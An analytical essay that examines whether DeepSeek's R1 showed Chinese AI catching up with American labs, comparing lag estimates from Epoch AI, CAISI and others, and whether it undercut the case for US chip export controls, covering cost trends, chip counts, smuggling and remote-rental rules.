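Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is easier to look for than theft by spies, because the owner of the copied model can search its own records. Aschenbrenner's chapter does not mention distillation. If DeepSeek did train on OpenAI's outputs, that would support the general claim that Chinese laboratories advance by taking American work, but it would lend much less support to his prediction that spies would steal the algorithms.

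## Whether R1 showed that China was catching up

The catch-up claim is harder to check against R1 than it looks. R1 was a Chinese model that came close to an American one, but the main texts of 2024 did not say how many months "close behind" meant, and the size of the gap in January 2025 depends on how it is measured. R1 was a month behind by one count, while by another China needed thirteen months to match what OpenAI already had when R1 came out.

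### Three measures of lag

The simplest measure is the interval between comparable releases. R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview and 34 days after the full o1. The 130 days is the better figure because DeepSeek had released its own preview before OpenAI released the full o1, so the 34 days mostly reflects when each company chose to finish its product.

Another way is to take a score that an American model reached and count the time until a Chinese model matched it. On the AIME mathematics exam R1 edged past o1, which again gives 34 days. A single exam is a poor guide, though, since R1 did worse than o1 in some other subjects. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150. The full o1 scores 142.7, and o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released alongside o1-preview,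 scores 136.6. R1 falls between them at 139.3 in Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models. DeepSeek's update of R1 in May 2025 scored 141.8, just short of o1, and a reasoning model that Alibaba released on 25 July scored 145.3. On this scale China took about seven months to match o1. (The scores move by a few tenths from one Epoch publication to the next, and most have a margin of error of two or three points, so the seven months is approximate.)

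R1's distance from models that American laboratories had built but not released is the hardest to measure, because outsiders can seldom see it. In this case, however, OpenAI had announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024, a month before R1, and it released the model on 16 April 2025. Epoch scores o3 about seven and a half points above R1. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so that difference amounts to roughly six months of progress.

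China ended up taking longer. In Epoch AI's figures from May 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scores slightly below o3. Kimi K2.5, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 27 January 2026, scores one point above it. Kimi K2.5 came out nine months after OpenAI released o3 and thirteen months after OpenAI announced it. A one-point difference is within the margin of error, so one could reasonably say that China matched o3 some months earlier. OpenAI also had four months to improve o3 between announcing and releasing it, and the version announced in December 2024 may have been weaker than the one Epoch scored.

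| Measure | From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval between releases | o1-preview | R1 | 130 days |
| Interval between releases | o1 | R1 | 34 days |
| Time to match a score (AIME) | o1 | R1 | 34 days |
| Time to match a score (Epoch's index) | o1 | Alibaba's model of July 2025 | About 7 months |
| Distance from unreleased models | Announcement of o3 | Kimi K2.5 | About 13 months |

A strict version of the catch-up claim is that Chinese models trailed by six months or less in January 2025. The interval between releases supports this, although Epoch's index puts the gap slightly above six months. Unreleased models are the more relevant comparison for which country would first hold a dangerous capability, and OpenAI's lead was clearest there. But DeepSeek presumably had unreleased work too, and nobody outside the company knows how good it was.

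### Amodei's seven to ten months

In his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published the week after R1's release, Amodei argued that people were focusing on the wrong model. He called V3 "the real innovation" and estimated that it came close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older.

Amodei was comparing training dates. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote, while DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December. The models' release dates are closer, just over six months apart (20 June and 26 December 2024). He added that Sonnet was still notably ahead on many tests, especially real programming work, so V3 had not fully caught up with it. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for tighter chip controls, but his estimate does not obviously support that argument, and it is close to what Epoch later found by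 a different method.

Amodei's account of R1 gives a reason to discount it as evidence that China was catching up. In early 2025, by his account, every company was spending little on the reinforcement learning that turns an ordinary model into a reasoning model, and raising that spending from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He called this a "crossover point", at which any company with a strong base model could briefly produce a good reasoning model. On this account, R1 showed that DeepSeek had a strong base model, which was already clear from V3. It also made China look closer than it would once companies began to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on the reasoning stage.

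Amodei's explanation was also a forecast. He expected the crossover to end "rapidly", so the lag should have grown during 2025 and 2026, but it mostly did not.

### What people could have known before January

Eric Schmidt is the only prominent person who gave a figure for the American lead over China in 2024 and changed his mind before R1. In May he told an audience at the AI Expo for National Competitiveness that the United States was ahead by "two or three years, probably", which in his world was "an eternity". He said China's biggest obstacle was a shortage of chips, according to Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI*. On 18 November, at a Harvard forum, he said the United States was falling behind. The Harvard Crimson reports that he credited China's subsidies, electricity supply and domestically made chips, and thought Chinese firms had managed to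 "assemble enough chips to pull it off".

DeepSeek opened R1-Lite-Preview to the public two days later, so Schmidt's reversal counts as a prediction rather than a reaction to R1. But it was too strong. OpenAI announced o3 a month after he spoke, and by Epoch's index every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. R1 was strong evidence against what he had said in May, but it did not show that his November claim was correct.

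| Date | Estimate | How it compares with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Schmidt: the US is two to three years ahead | Far too long |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner: China's best models match the second tier of US laboratories | Fair at the time; R1 was better than that seven months later |
| 18 November 2024 | Schmidt: the US is falling behind | Wrong about who led |
| 20 November 2024 | Seth, a commenter: China is "not so far behind" | Right, but he was reacting to R1's preview |

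Altman and the congressional commission gave no figure for the gap between the United States and China, so R1 could not confirm one. R1 most clearly proved wrong the people who had assumed that the United States was years ahead.

There were other signs before R1 that China was catching up. *Scientific American*'s account of a Stanford University report on AI in 2024 says that the American lead in model quality disappeared that year. It also says that in 2023 the best Chinese models had trailed by nearly 20 percentage points on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. MMLU is weak evidence that the lead had gone altogether, because strong models were all scoring close to the maximum and the test could barely distinguish them. But it does show that the gap was shrinking well before R1. V3 came out in December, and Amodei writes that Anthropic took notice of it then.

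Bayes' rule can illustrate how little R1 added for people who had already followed the news closely. (These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones.) Suppose one of them gave the catch-up claim a 30% chance in mid-2024 and 60% by the end of December, after R1-Lite-Preview and V3. By then a full model close to o1 was likely whether or not China was catching up in general, say 90% likely if it was and 75% if it was not. R1 would then raise this person's estimate to 0.54 ÷ (0.54 + 0.30), or about 64%. Somebody who had ignored DeepSeek until 20 January would have to make the whole adjustment at once, which may be why R1 seemed like such strong evidence to so many people.

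R1 did settle one doubt, because its public weights let anyone with enough chips check DeepSeek's scores. That had not been possible with the November preview.

### A competitor by a different route

Aschenbrenner was right that a serious Chinese competitor would appear, but he expected it to rely on stolen algorithms, Chinese-made chips and an enormous buildout. DeepSeek says R1 came from careful engineering on about two thousand Nvidia chips of a type designed for lawful sale to China, and needed neither Chinese-made chips nor an enormous buildout.

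Amodei, who had no reason to flatter DeepSeek, described the engineering as "genuine and impressive". Besides the mixture of experts, he singled out its handling of the key-value cache, which stores a model's work on earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to repeat it. He also cited a report that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation in total. If that is right, DeepSeek was much better equipped than the two-thousand-chip cluster suggests. But even then, Amodei guessed, the major American companies had two to three times as many.

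Schmidt's November explanation also fits R1 poorly. He pointed to subsidies, electric power and Chinese chips, but DeepSeek's account of R1 relies on none of them.

Aschenbrenner's remaining reason is the theft of algorithms. R1 supports the general claim that a Chinese laboratory could get close, but unless evidence of copying turns up, it gives little support to his reasons for expecting this.

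### The lag after R1

One quick match could have been luck or a result of the crossover Amodei described. The better test of the catch-up claim is whether Chinese laboratories went on matching American models after a few months.

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has evaluated DeepSeek's models repeatedly. In September 2025 it reported that they lagged American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. The evaluation compared R1, its May update and the newer V3.1 with GPT-5, two smaller OpenAI models and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, according to GovConExec's *NIST Review*. R1 was at a disadvantage because GPT-5 was almost seven months newer. CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released that November, and judged it the best Chinese model yet but only a modest improvement on V3.1. It also noted that more Chinese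 companies were now building models near the front of the field, so the country no longer depended on DeepSeek.

CAISI's most useful result came in May 2026. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the company's new flagship, was about eight months behind the frontier. It borrowed its method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

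probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated the abilities of 35 models and the difficulty of the tasks from the models' results on 16 benchmarks. On its scale, a model succeeds half the time when its ability equals a task's difficulty, and each additional 200 points triples its odds of success. V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. To estimate how far V4 lagged, CAISI looked for an American model of similar ability and found GPT-5, which was eight months old.

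On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. The two sides' results differ mainly because they used different tests.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
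| Moving programs between languages (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 kept up with Opus 4.6 on well-known public tests but fell well behind on PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, whose questions are not public. DeepSeek may have tuned V4 towards familiar tests, but the hidden tests also cover different skills, and V4 may be weaker at those.

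CAISI belongs to the department that enforces the chip controls, and its choice of tests and weights affects the estimated gap. It gave five subject areas equal weight, but for V4 it used only one test each for hacking and abstract reasoning, so those two tests carried about two fifths of the weight. V4 did badly on both. However, CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond. A gap of eight months is credible for a broad set of skills, and two months is credible for the skills that DeepSeek advertises.

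Other estimates mostly lie between the two. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the best Chinese open-weight models, including V4 Pro, trailed frontier closed models by four to seven months. NDTV reports that the institute's earlier estimate was six to ten months for most of 2025, but The Decoder says that range applied to the start of the year.

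Epoch AI has also measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. It found a gap of three months in an earlier comparison and four months for January to May 2026. This gap differs from China's lag, although it is often quoted as such, because some open models are American and some Chinese models are closed.

SPAR, an AI safety research programme, tracked 447 models and found in March 2026 that the measured gap between the United States and China varied almost fivefold depending on the metric. It also found that laboratories report scores about five percentage points higher than independent testers do, and that this difference did not vary significantly between American and Chinese laboratories. So the dispute about V4 is probably not due to Chinese companies being unusually dishonest about their scores.

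### Kimi K3

According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American officials and executives could point to estimates that China was six to twelve months behind until July 2026. On 16 July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Anthropic's Fable 5 until early 2027.

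Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, scored K3 at 57 on its Intelligence Index, a composite of nine evaluations. That put K3 third, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Opus 4.8 came out 49 days before K3. GPT-5.5 came out twelve weeks before K3. A lag of two or three months would be the shortest in the record.

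K3's results were very uneven. It was the first Chinese model to top a ranking in which people vote on how well models build web pages. But on the hardest section of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, it scored about 39%, while some American models scored close to 90%, The Decoder reported.

British and American government testers found a similar weakness in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On a separate set of 41 browser flaws, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choosing, while the best American models did so on an average of 20. K3 still comfortably beat GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking a month earlier, and finished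 the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The tests were few and covered only hacking.

Some commentators concluded that China had drawn level with the United States. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that China lagged by six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. His claim holds for a composite of office and programming tasks but not for difficult mathematics and hacking. It also described the position in July, and Taboga observes that American companies answered K3 with rapid releases of their own.

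### The forecast of nine months

In late November 2026, however, several journalists reported that Chinese models might fall behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, wrote that they might fall behind by up to nine months. This matches an internal estimate by DeepSeek researchers, described in The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). In October, the researchers estimated that DeepSeek was three to six months behind the leading American models, and thought the gap could grow to nine months if American companies completely cut off distillation.

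Nine months is therefore a conditional forecast, not a measurement. It would have precedent, since it is only slightly longer than CAISI's figure from May and well short of Epoch's maximum of fourteen.

There are already signs of delay. Z.AI, which makes GLM-5.2, missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter told reporters that the launch could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects twelve or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. If each new Moonshot model started out as far behind the frontier as before, doubling the interval would add about three months to the company's average lag and six to its lag just before a release. But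 China's lag depends on the country's best model at any moment, and another Chinese company could release a better one while Moonshot's next model is delayed.

| Period | Who measured | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months |
| Mid-2026 | UK AISI | Chinese open-weight models and closed frontier models | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
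| July 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3 and American models | Level with models 7 to 12 weeks old |
| October 2026 | DeepSeek researchers | Their own models and American ones | 3 to 6 months; 9 without distillation |

The rows use different tests, so the last column does not show a trend. Comparing each organisation's estimates with its own earlier ones is safer. UK AISI's estimate of the lag fell. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, which measures the gap in performance rather than time, put it at 6% in June 2026, compared with 10% to 15% over the previous year. Epoch's estimate of the gap between open and closed models hardly changed, and CAISI described eight months as the usual American lead. These estimates support the view that the gap was steady up to the spring of 2026 and closing in the summer. The claim that it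 is widening rests on delays and forecasts that are a few weeks old.

The gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. Epoch finds that the best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year on its index, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. A seven-month lag therefore equals about 3.5 points at the slower rate and about 8 at the faster one.

The available record supports the claim that China was catching up. Chinese laboratories have repeatedly matched American models some months later, and R1 was an early example. The record does not support Altman's stronger claim that authoritarian governments would "ultimately overtake" the United States. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out that Chinese progress draws partly on American inputs, such as the outputs of American models. A laboratory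 that depends on those inputs can follow closely for years, but it would need another source of progress to surpass the models it learns from.

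## Whether R1 refuted the case for withholding chips

R1 refuted the claim that American chip controls were already holding Chinese AI years behind in January 2025. It is much weaker evidence about whether controls could hold China back later, once the best models needed far more chips than DeepSeek had.

The case for withholding chips rests on four premises:

- the most capable AI needs a very large amount of compute;
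- export controls can deny China that much compute;
- neither more efficient methods nor Chinese-made chips can make up the shortfall;
- the lag that results is long enough to matter.

If any of these is false, the case fails. Critics of the export controls thought R1 had shown that good AI no longer needed much compute, or that Chinese engineers had learned to manage without it because it was scarce. The fullest reply was Amodei's essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

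### Amodei's cost arithmetic

Amodei started from scaling laws, the finding that spending more on training gives steadily better models. In his made-up example, a $1 million model solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. Better methods lower the cost of reaching each level of performance. If engineers double the efficiency of training, a model that used to cost $100 million costs $50 million.

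Amodei argued that companies do not keep such savings, because a smarter model is worth so much that they spend the same money, or more, on a better one. His figures also show why efficiency alone does not help the side with fewer chips catch up. Suppose an American company can spend $100 million and a Chinese one $10 million, and their models solve 60% and 40% of the tasks. A tenfold gain in efficiency that both can use raises those scores to 80% and 60%, which leaves the Chinese company still 20 points behind. To close the gap, it would need methods that its rivals lack, but DeepSeek published its methods, and CSIS reports that American companies were soon applying them.

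He then asked whether V3 was cheaper than anyone should have expected. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. V3 was also weaker than the best American models of a year earlier, by his estimate about as much weaker as if its makers had spent half as much. The two factors multiply:

expected saving = 4 (a year of falling costs) × 2 (a weaker model) = 8

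So a V3 that cost an eighth as much as year-old American models would have been on trend. Checking whether it beat the trend requires the cost of an American model, but Amodei said only that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. The table compares DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million with three possible values for that cost.

| Assumed cost of Sonnet | On-trend cost of V3 | Actual saving |
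|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $2.5 million | 3.6 times |
| $30 million | $3.75 million | 5.4 times |
| $50 million | $6.25 million | 9.0 times |

If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper, which is a smaller drop than the trend predicts. V3 beats the trend only if Sonnet cost more than about $45 million. This fits Amodei's conclusion that V3 was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

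However, the factor of eight is slightly too high by his own dates, because Anthropic may have trained Sonnet only nine months before he wrote. Over nine months, a fourfold annual fall comes to a factor of about 2.8, which reduces the expected saving to a factor of 5.7 and puts V3 almost exactly on trend.

Amodei's fourfold rate was a guess, but an independent estimate agrees with it. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), from the American policy research organisation RAND, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Chip performance for a given price also doubles every two years, a factor of 1.4 a year, so the combined gain is about fourfold a year.

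The factor of two for V3 being weaker than Sonnet is less certain, because it is a competitor's judgement. If V3 had been as good as Sonnet, the trend would have predicted a fourfold saving, and a 5.4-fold saving would have been somewhat better than expected.

The choice of American model matters even more. Meta's Llama 3.1 came out five months before V3 and used eleven times as many chip-hours. The trend implies less than a twofold reduction over five months, so V3 looks exceptional compared with Llama, though ordinary compared with Sonnet. Meta had published its figures but Anthropic had not, so people outside the American laboratories had reason to be surprised in January 2025, even if Amodei did not.

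V3 continued a years-long fall in the price of a fixed level of ability. None of this shows that the best AI needs little compute. DeepSeek evidently thought that scale still mattered. In a job advertisement quoted by CSIS, the company called AGI the "violent beauty of model x data x computing power".

### Tens of thousands of chips, or millions

Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" most likely in 2026 or 2027, and thought building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips, worth about $1 billion. He did not believe the controls were meant to stop a Chinese company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. A company can hide $1 billion of purchases, he wrote, but it would struggle to hide $10 billion, and a million chips may be hard to smuggle because of their bulk.

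He described two futures. If China gets millions of chips, the world becomes bipolar, with very powerful AI in both the United States and China. He feared that China could then take the lead, because it has a large industrial base and could direct more talent and money to military uses. If China does not get the chips, the world is unipolar, at least for a time, and only the United States and its allies have such systems. That lead might last, because AI can help build better AI. He thought only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting the chips, and that the controls were therefore the most important influence on which future comes about.

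Because of this distinction, R1 neither refutes nor supports the chip claim. A model trained on two thousand chips was about as likely to appear whether or not the controls could stop China from getting two million. Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's releases made the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". That can be true in the sense that a more capable rival makes effective controls more valuable, without making them more likely to work.

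In *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, Geopolitechs translated a Chinese engineer's rebuttal that had circulated widely in China. The engineer agreed with Amodei that DeepSeek's achievement was a predictable step along a known path, and that the controls would delay some Chinese breakthroughs. But he compared AI to energy, semiconductors and cloud computing, where several countries end up with the technology and restrictions affect only how quickly they get it. Amodei holds nearly the opposite view. At Davos in January 2026 he called selling AI chips to China "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*.

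The dispute over withholding chips is mainly about whether a lag in AI matters, and R1 is not evidence for either view. A country that is a year late would lose some growth if AI spreads like electricity, but that year could be decisive if AI soon speeds up its own development.

### How many chips DeepSeek had

The figure of 50,000 comes from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm that cited anonymous industry sources. The figure covers Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, which include the H100, H800 and H20. Amodei had called them all H100s in interviews, and he corrected this in a footnote.

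The mix of chips matters because their processing power differs so much. According to RAND, the H100 has 6.7 times the processing power of the H20. The A100, from the previous generation, has about a third of the H100's. Applying these ratios to SemiAnalysis's breakdown, as CSIS reports it, gives a rough total for training.

| Chip | Reported number | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
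| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 |
| A100 | 10,000 | 3,300 |
| Total | 60,000 | About 28,000 |

Amodei's guess implies that the major American companies had 100,000 to 150,000 chips each, two to three times DeepSeek's number. In processing power, the ratio is closer to four or five to one, if the American chips were mostly H100s. He also wrote that DeepSeek was not "substantially more resource-constrained" than American companies, which is hard to accept given these numbers, at least for training. The gap was smaller for running models, a task that suits the H20.

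Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the export controls. If SemiAnalysis is right about the 10,000 H100s, somebody broke the law to supply them, because Nvidia could never sell that chip to China. At $20,000 to $25,000 each, they would have cost $200 million to $250 million, an amount smugglers could handle. CSIS describes eight smuggling networks that journalists at The Information interviewed in mid-2024, each with evidence of Chinese deals worth more than $100 million. Some smugglers prepared for inspections by copying the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines. The trade seems to have begun only after October 2023. Before then, Chinese companies could lawfully buy the H800 and had little reason to pay smugglers for an H100.

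DeepSeek did not need smuggled chips to train V3 or R1, if its account of the H800 runs is accurate, though extra chips would still have helped with the experiments that preceded those runs. A more serious allegation came in December 2025, when The Information reported that DeepSeek was building its next model with thousands of chips that smugglers had dismantled abroad and carried into China. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of this and that such smuggling "seems far-fetched", according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026).

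A year later, on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded the general point about smuggling to a Senate committee: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He still maintained that Nvidia itself had followed the rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Amodei read DeepSeek's mix of chips as a sign that the controls were working, since without them the company would probably have bought only H100s. Half of the reported chips were H20s, which gives his argument some support. But the controls succeed only if the weaker chips hold DeepSeek back, and in January 2025 they had not held it back much.

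### A test of weak controls

RAND and CSIS both defended the controls, arguing that R1 was a test of a faulty version that left the H800 on sale for a year. High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent, had also bought 10,000 A100s before there were any controls. CSIS therefore attributes much of DeepSeek's success to the delayed effect of the flawed first rules.

Loopholes further up the supply chain helped Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips. RAND cites reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made at least hundreds of thousands of AI chip dies (the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits) for Huawei in violation of the rules. Chinese companies also had time to stockpile high-bandwidth memory, because news that Washington planned to restrict it got out in July 2024, five months before the restriction began.

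RAND argues that prompt and effective rules would have forced DeepSeek to train V3 on H20s. The H20 has 6.7 times less processing power than the H800, so by a rough calculation V3's main run would have taken about a year on 2,048 chips instead of 54 days. But DeepSeek reportedly had 30,000 H20s. If it had used all of them, and they had worked together as well as the H800s did, the run would have taken about 25 days. Banning the H800 sooner would have made V3 more expensive and harder to train, but would not have prevented it while Nvidia could sell H20s. Amodei and RAND both wanted the H20 banned for similar reasons, although they were mainly concerned with its use in running models.

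The point about weak controls is correct for the H800, so R1 did not prove that all chip controls are futile. But defenders of the controls who make this point also concede that the controls failed at their main purpose for their first year. Their argument also implies that Chinese laboratories should have started to fall behind once the United States closed the loopholes.

### Whether scarcity made DeepSeek more efficient

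On the day Amodei published his essay, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding China up. In its account, American engineers with nearly unlimited chips feel little pressure to use them well, while Chinese engineers could not succeed by brute force and had to invent more efficient methods. When China makes its own advanced chips, it will have the better methods as well.

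Some of the evidence supports this. V3's workarounds for the H800's slow interconnect show that the controls influenced which savings DeepSeek looked for.

That does not show that DeepSeek gained overall. Suppose the controls leave a laboratory with a quarter of the compute it would otherwise have had. To gain overall, it must become more than four times as efficient as it would have been with plentiful chips, and its rivals must be unable to copy the improvement. If V3's cost was roughly on trend, there is no sign of so large an extra gain. The comparison with Llama is the best evidence of such a gain, but it may only show that Meta was wasteful.

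RAND adds that if less compute produced better innovation, start-ups with few chips would lead the field. CSIS points out that High-Flyer was obsessed with efficient computing before the controls existed. CSIS also asks how far China would have got with unrestricted access to chips, a question Brookings leaves out. Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so any it had sold to China would mostly have been diverted from American customers.

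Amodei replied to Brookings that the controls were "not the main factor" behind DeepSeek's innovations, which he attributed to very talented engineers. His reply counters the charge that the controls backfired, but it also weakens the case that they worked, because they had little effect on DeepSeek if it was barely short of chips.

The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, contradicted both of them. In July 2024 he said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". This was six months before R1, when few people outside China were paying attention to him, so he was probably not saying it for effect. His remark is the best evidence from the period that the controls hampered DeepSeek, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they helped it.

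The shortage became visible when R1 attracted millions of users. DeepSeek's service had outages, and the company temporarily stopped accepting new registrations. It blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks a lack of chips was the more likely cause. Reasoning models make such a shortage worse because they generate so much text before they answer. A company that can train a good reasoning model on a few thousand chips may still need many times more to offer it to the public.

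### What happened to the controls after R1

Closing the loopholes in early 2025 would have made the next two years a fair test of the case for withholding chips, but the Trump administration tightened some controls and loosened others.

| Date | American decision | Effect on Chinese access |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Stops sales of the H20 | Less |
| May 2025 | Declines to enforce the diffusion framework | More |
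| July 2025 | Decides to allow the H20 again | More |
| 2026 | Allows the H200, taking 25% of the revenue | More |
| November 2026 | Requires licences for large-scale renting abroad | Less |

The H200 decision was the most surprising. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, so in 2026 the United States was willing to sell China a better chip than the H800 it had banned in 2023. Few H200s seem to have reached China. Nvidia stopped shipping them there although it had some of the licences it needed, and Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) connects this with Beijing's campaign to make Chinese companies use domestic chips. At least part of China's shortage in 2026 was therefore its own government's choice rather than the result of American controls.

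Chinese companies found a larger supply by renting. "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it," the investor Stephen Wu told AFP. A company in Shenzhen could lawfully make remote use of chips in a Malaysian data centre, even if it could not have imported them. Brookings had pointed out this weakness in January 2025, but Amodei's essay does not discuss it. Amodei may have been right that nobody could smuggle a million chips into China, but the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that Chinese companies would have rented access to the equivalent of about one million H100s by the end of 2026, and 2.8 million a year later.

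The Commerce Department moved to close this route on 16 November 2026, in a rule that took effect three days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s would have been almost three times the limit.

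Sites that share their work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a cluster between linked buildings. A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centres, but these would be of little use for training one large model. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the department considers likely routes for diversion. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) adds that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must identify their end users.

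Chinese companies reacted as though the rule would hurt. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that "it sets everyone back in China", and Alibaba said it might scale back its data-centre expansion. Bankers paused a proposed $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site that would have served ByteDance, TikTok's owner. One analyst estimates that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese companies. These companies have some reason to exaggerate the damage, since public complaints might help them get licences or subsidies. Even so, their reaction is hard to reconcile with the claim that R1 had made chips unimportant.

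### DeepSeek's shortage and Huawei's chips

DeepSeek's history after R1 bears on whether better methods and Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's. It released V4 on 24 April 2026, sixteen months after V3. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* quotes a Chinese publication whose inside sources said the company had suffered a serious training failure in mid-2025 while adapting its work to different chips. They also said that DeepSeek had postponed work on images and other media because it was short of computing power and cash, so Liang's earlier confidence about money had evidently not lasted.

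V4 came in two versions, Pro and the smaller Flash. DeepSeek charged up to twelve times as much for Pro as for Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity", and expected to cut Pro's price sharply once Huawei's new Ascend 950 systems became available. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, noted that V4's design got more out of limited compute and that other Chinese laboratories could copy it.

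Accounts differ on how much Huawei contributed. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's processors to train V4. According to the Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which follows a Reuters report, Huawei claimed a role in only part of Flash's training. DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips. The Daily Star's account fits better with *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026), which reported in June that Chinese chipmakers did well at running finished models but were struggling with the much harder job of training them.

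By autumn Liang was telling investors that training on domestic chips was a major priority, and he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, calls this a crucial test of a Chinese alternative to Nvidia.

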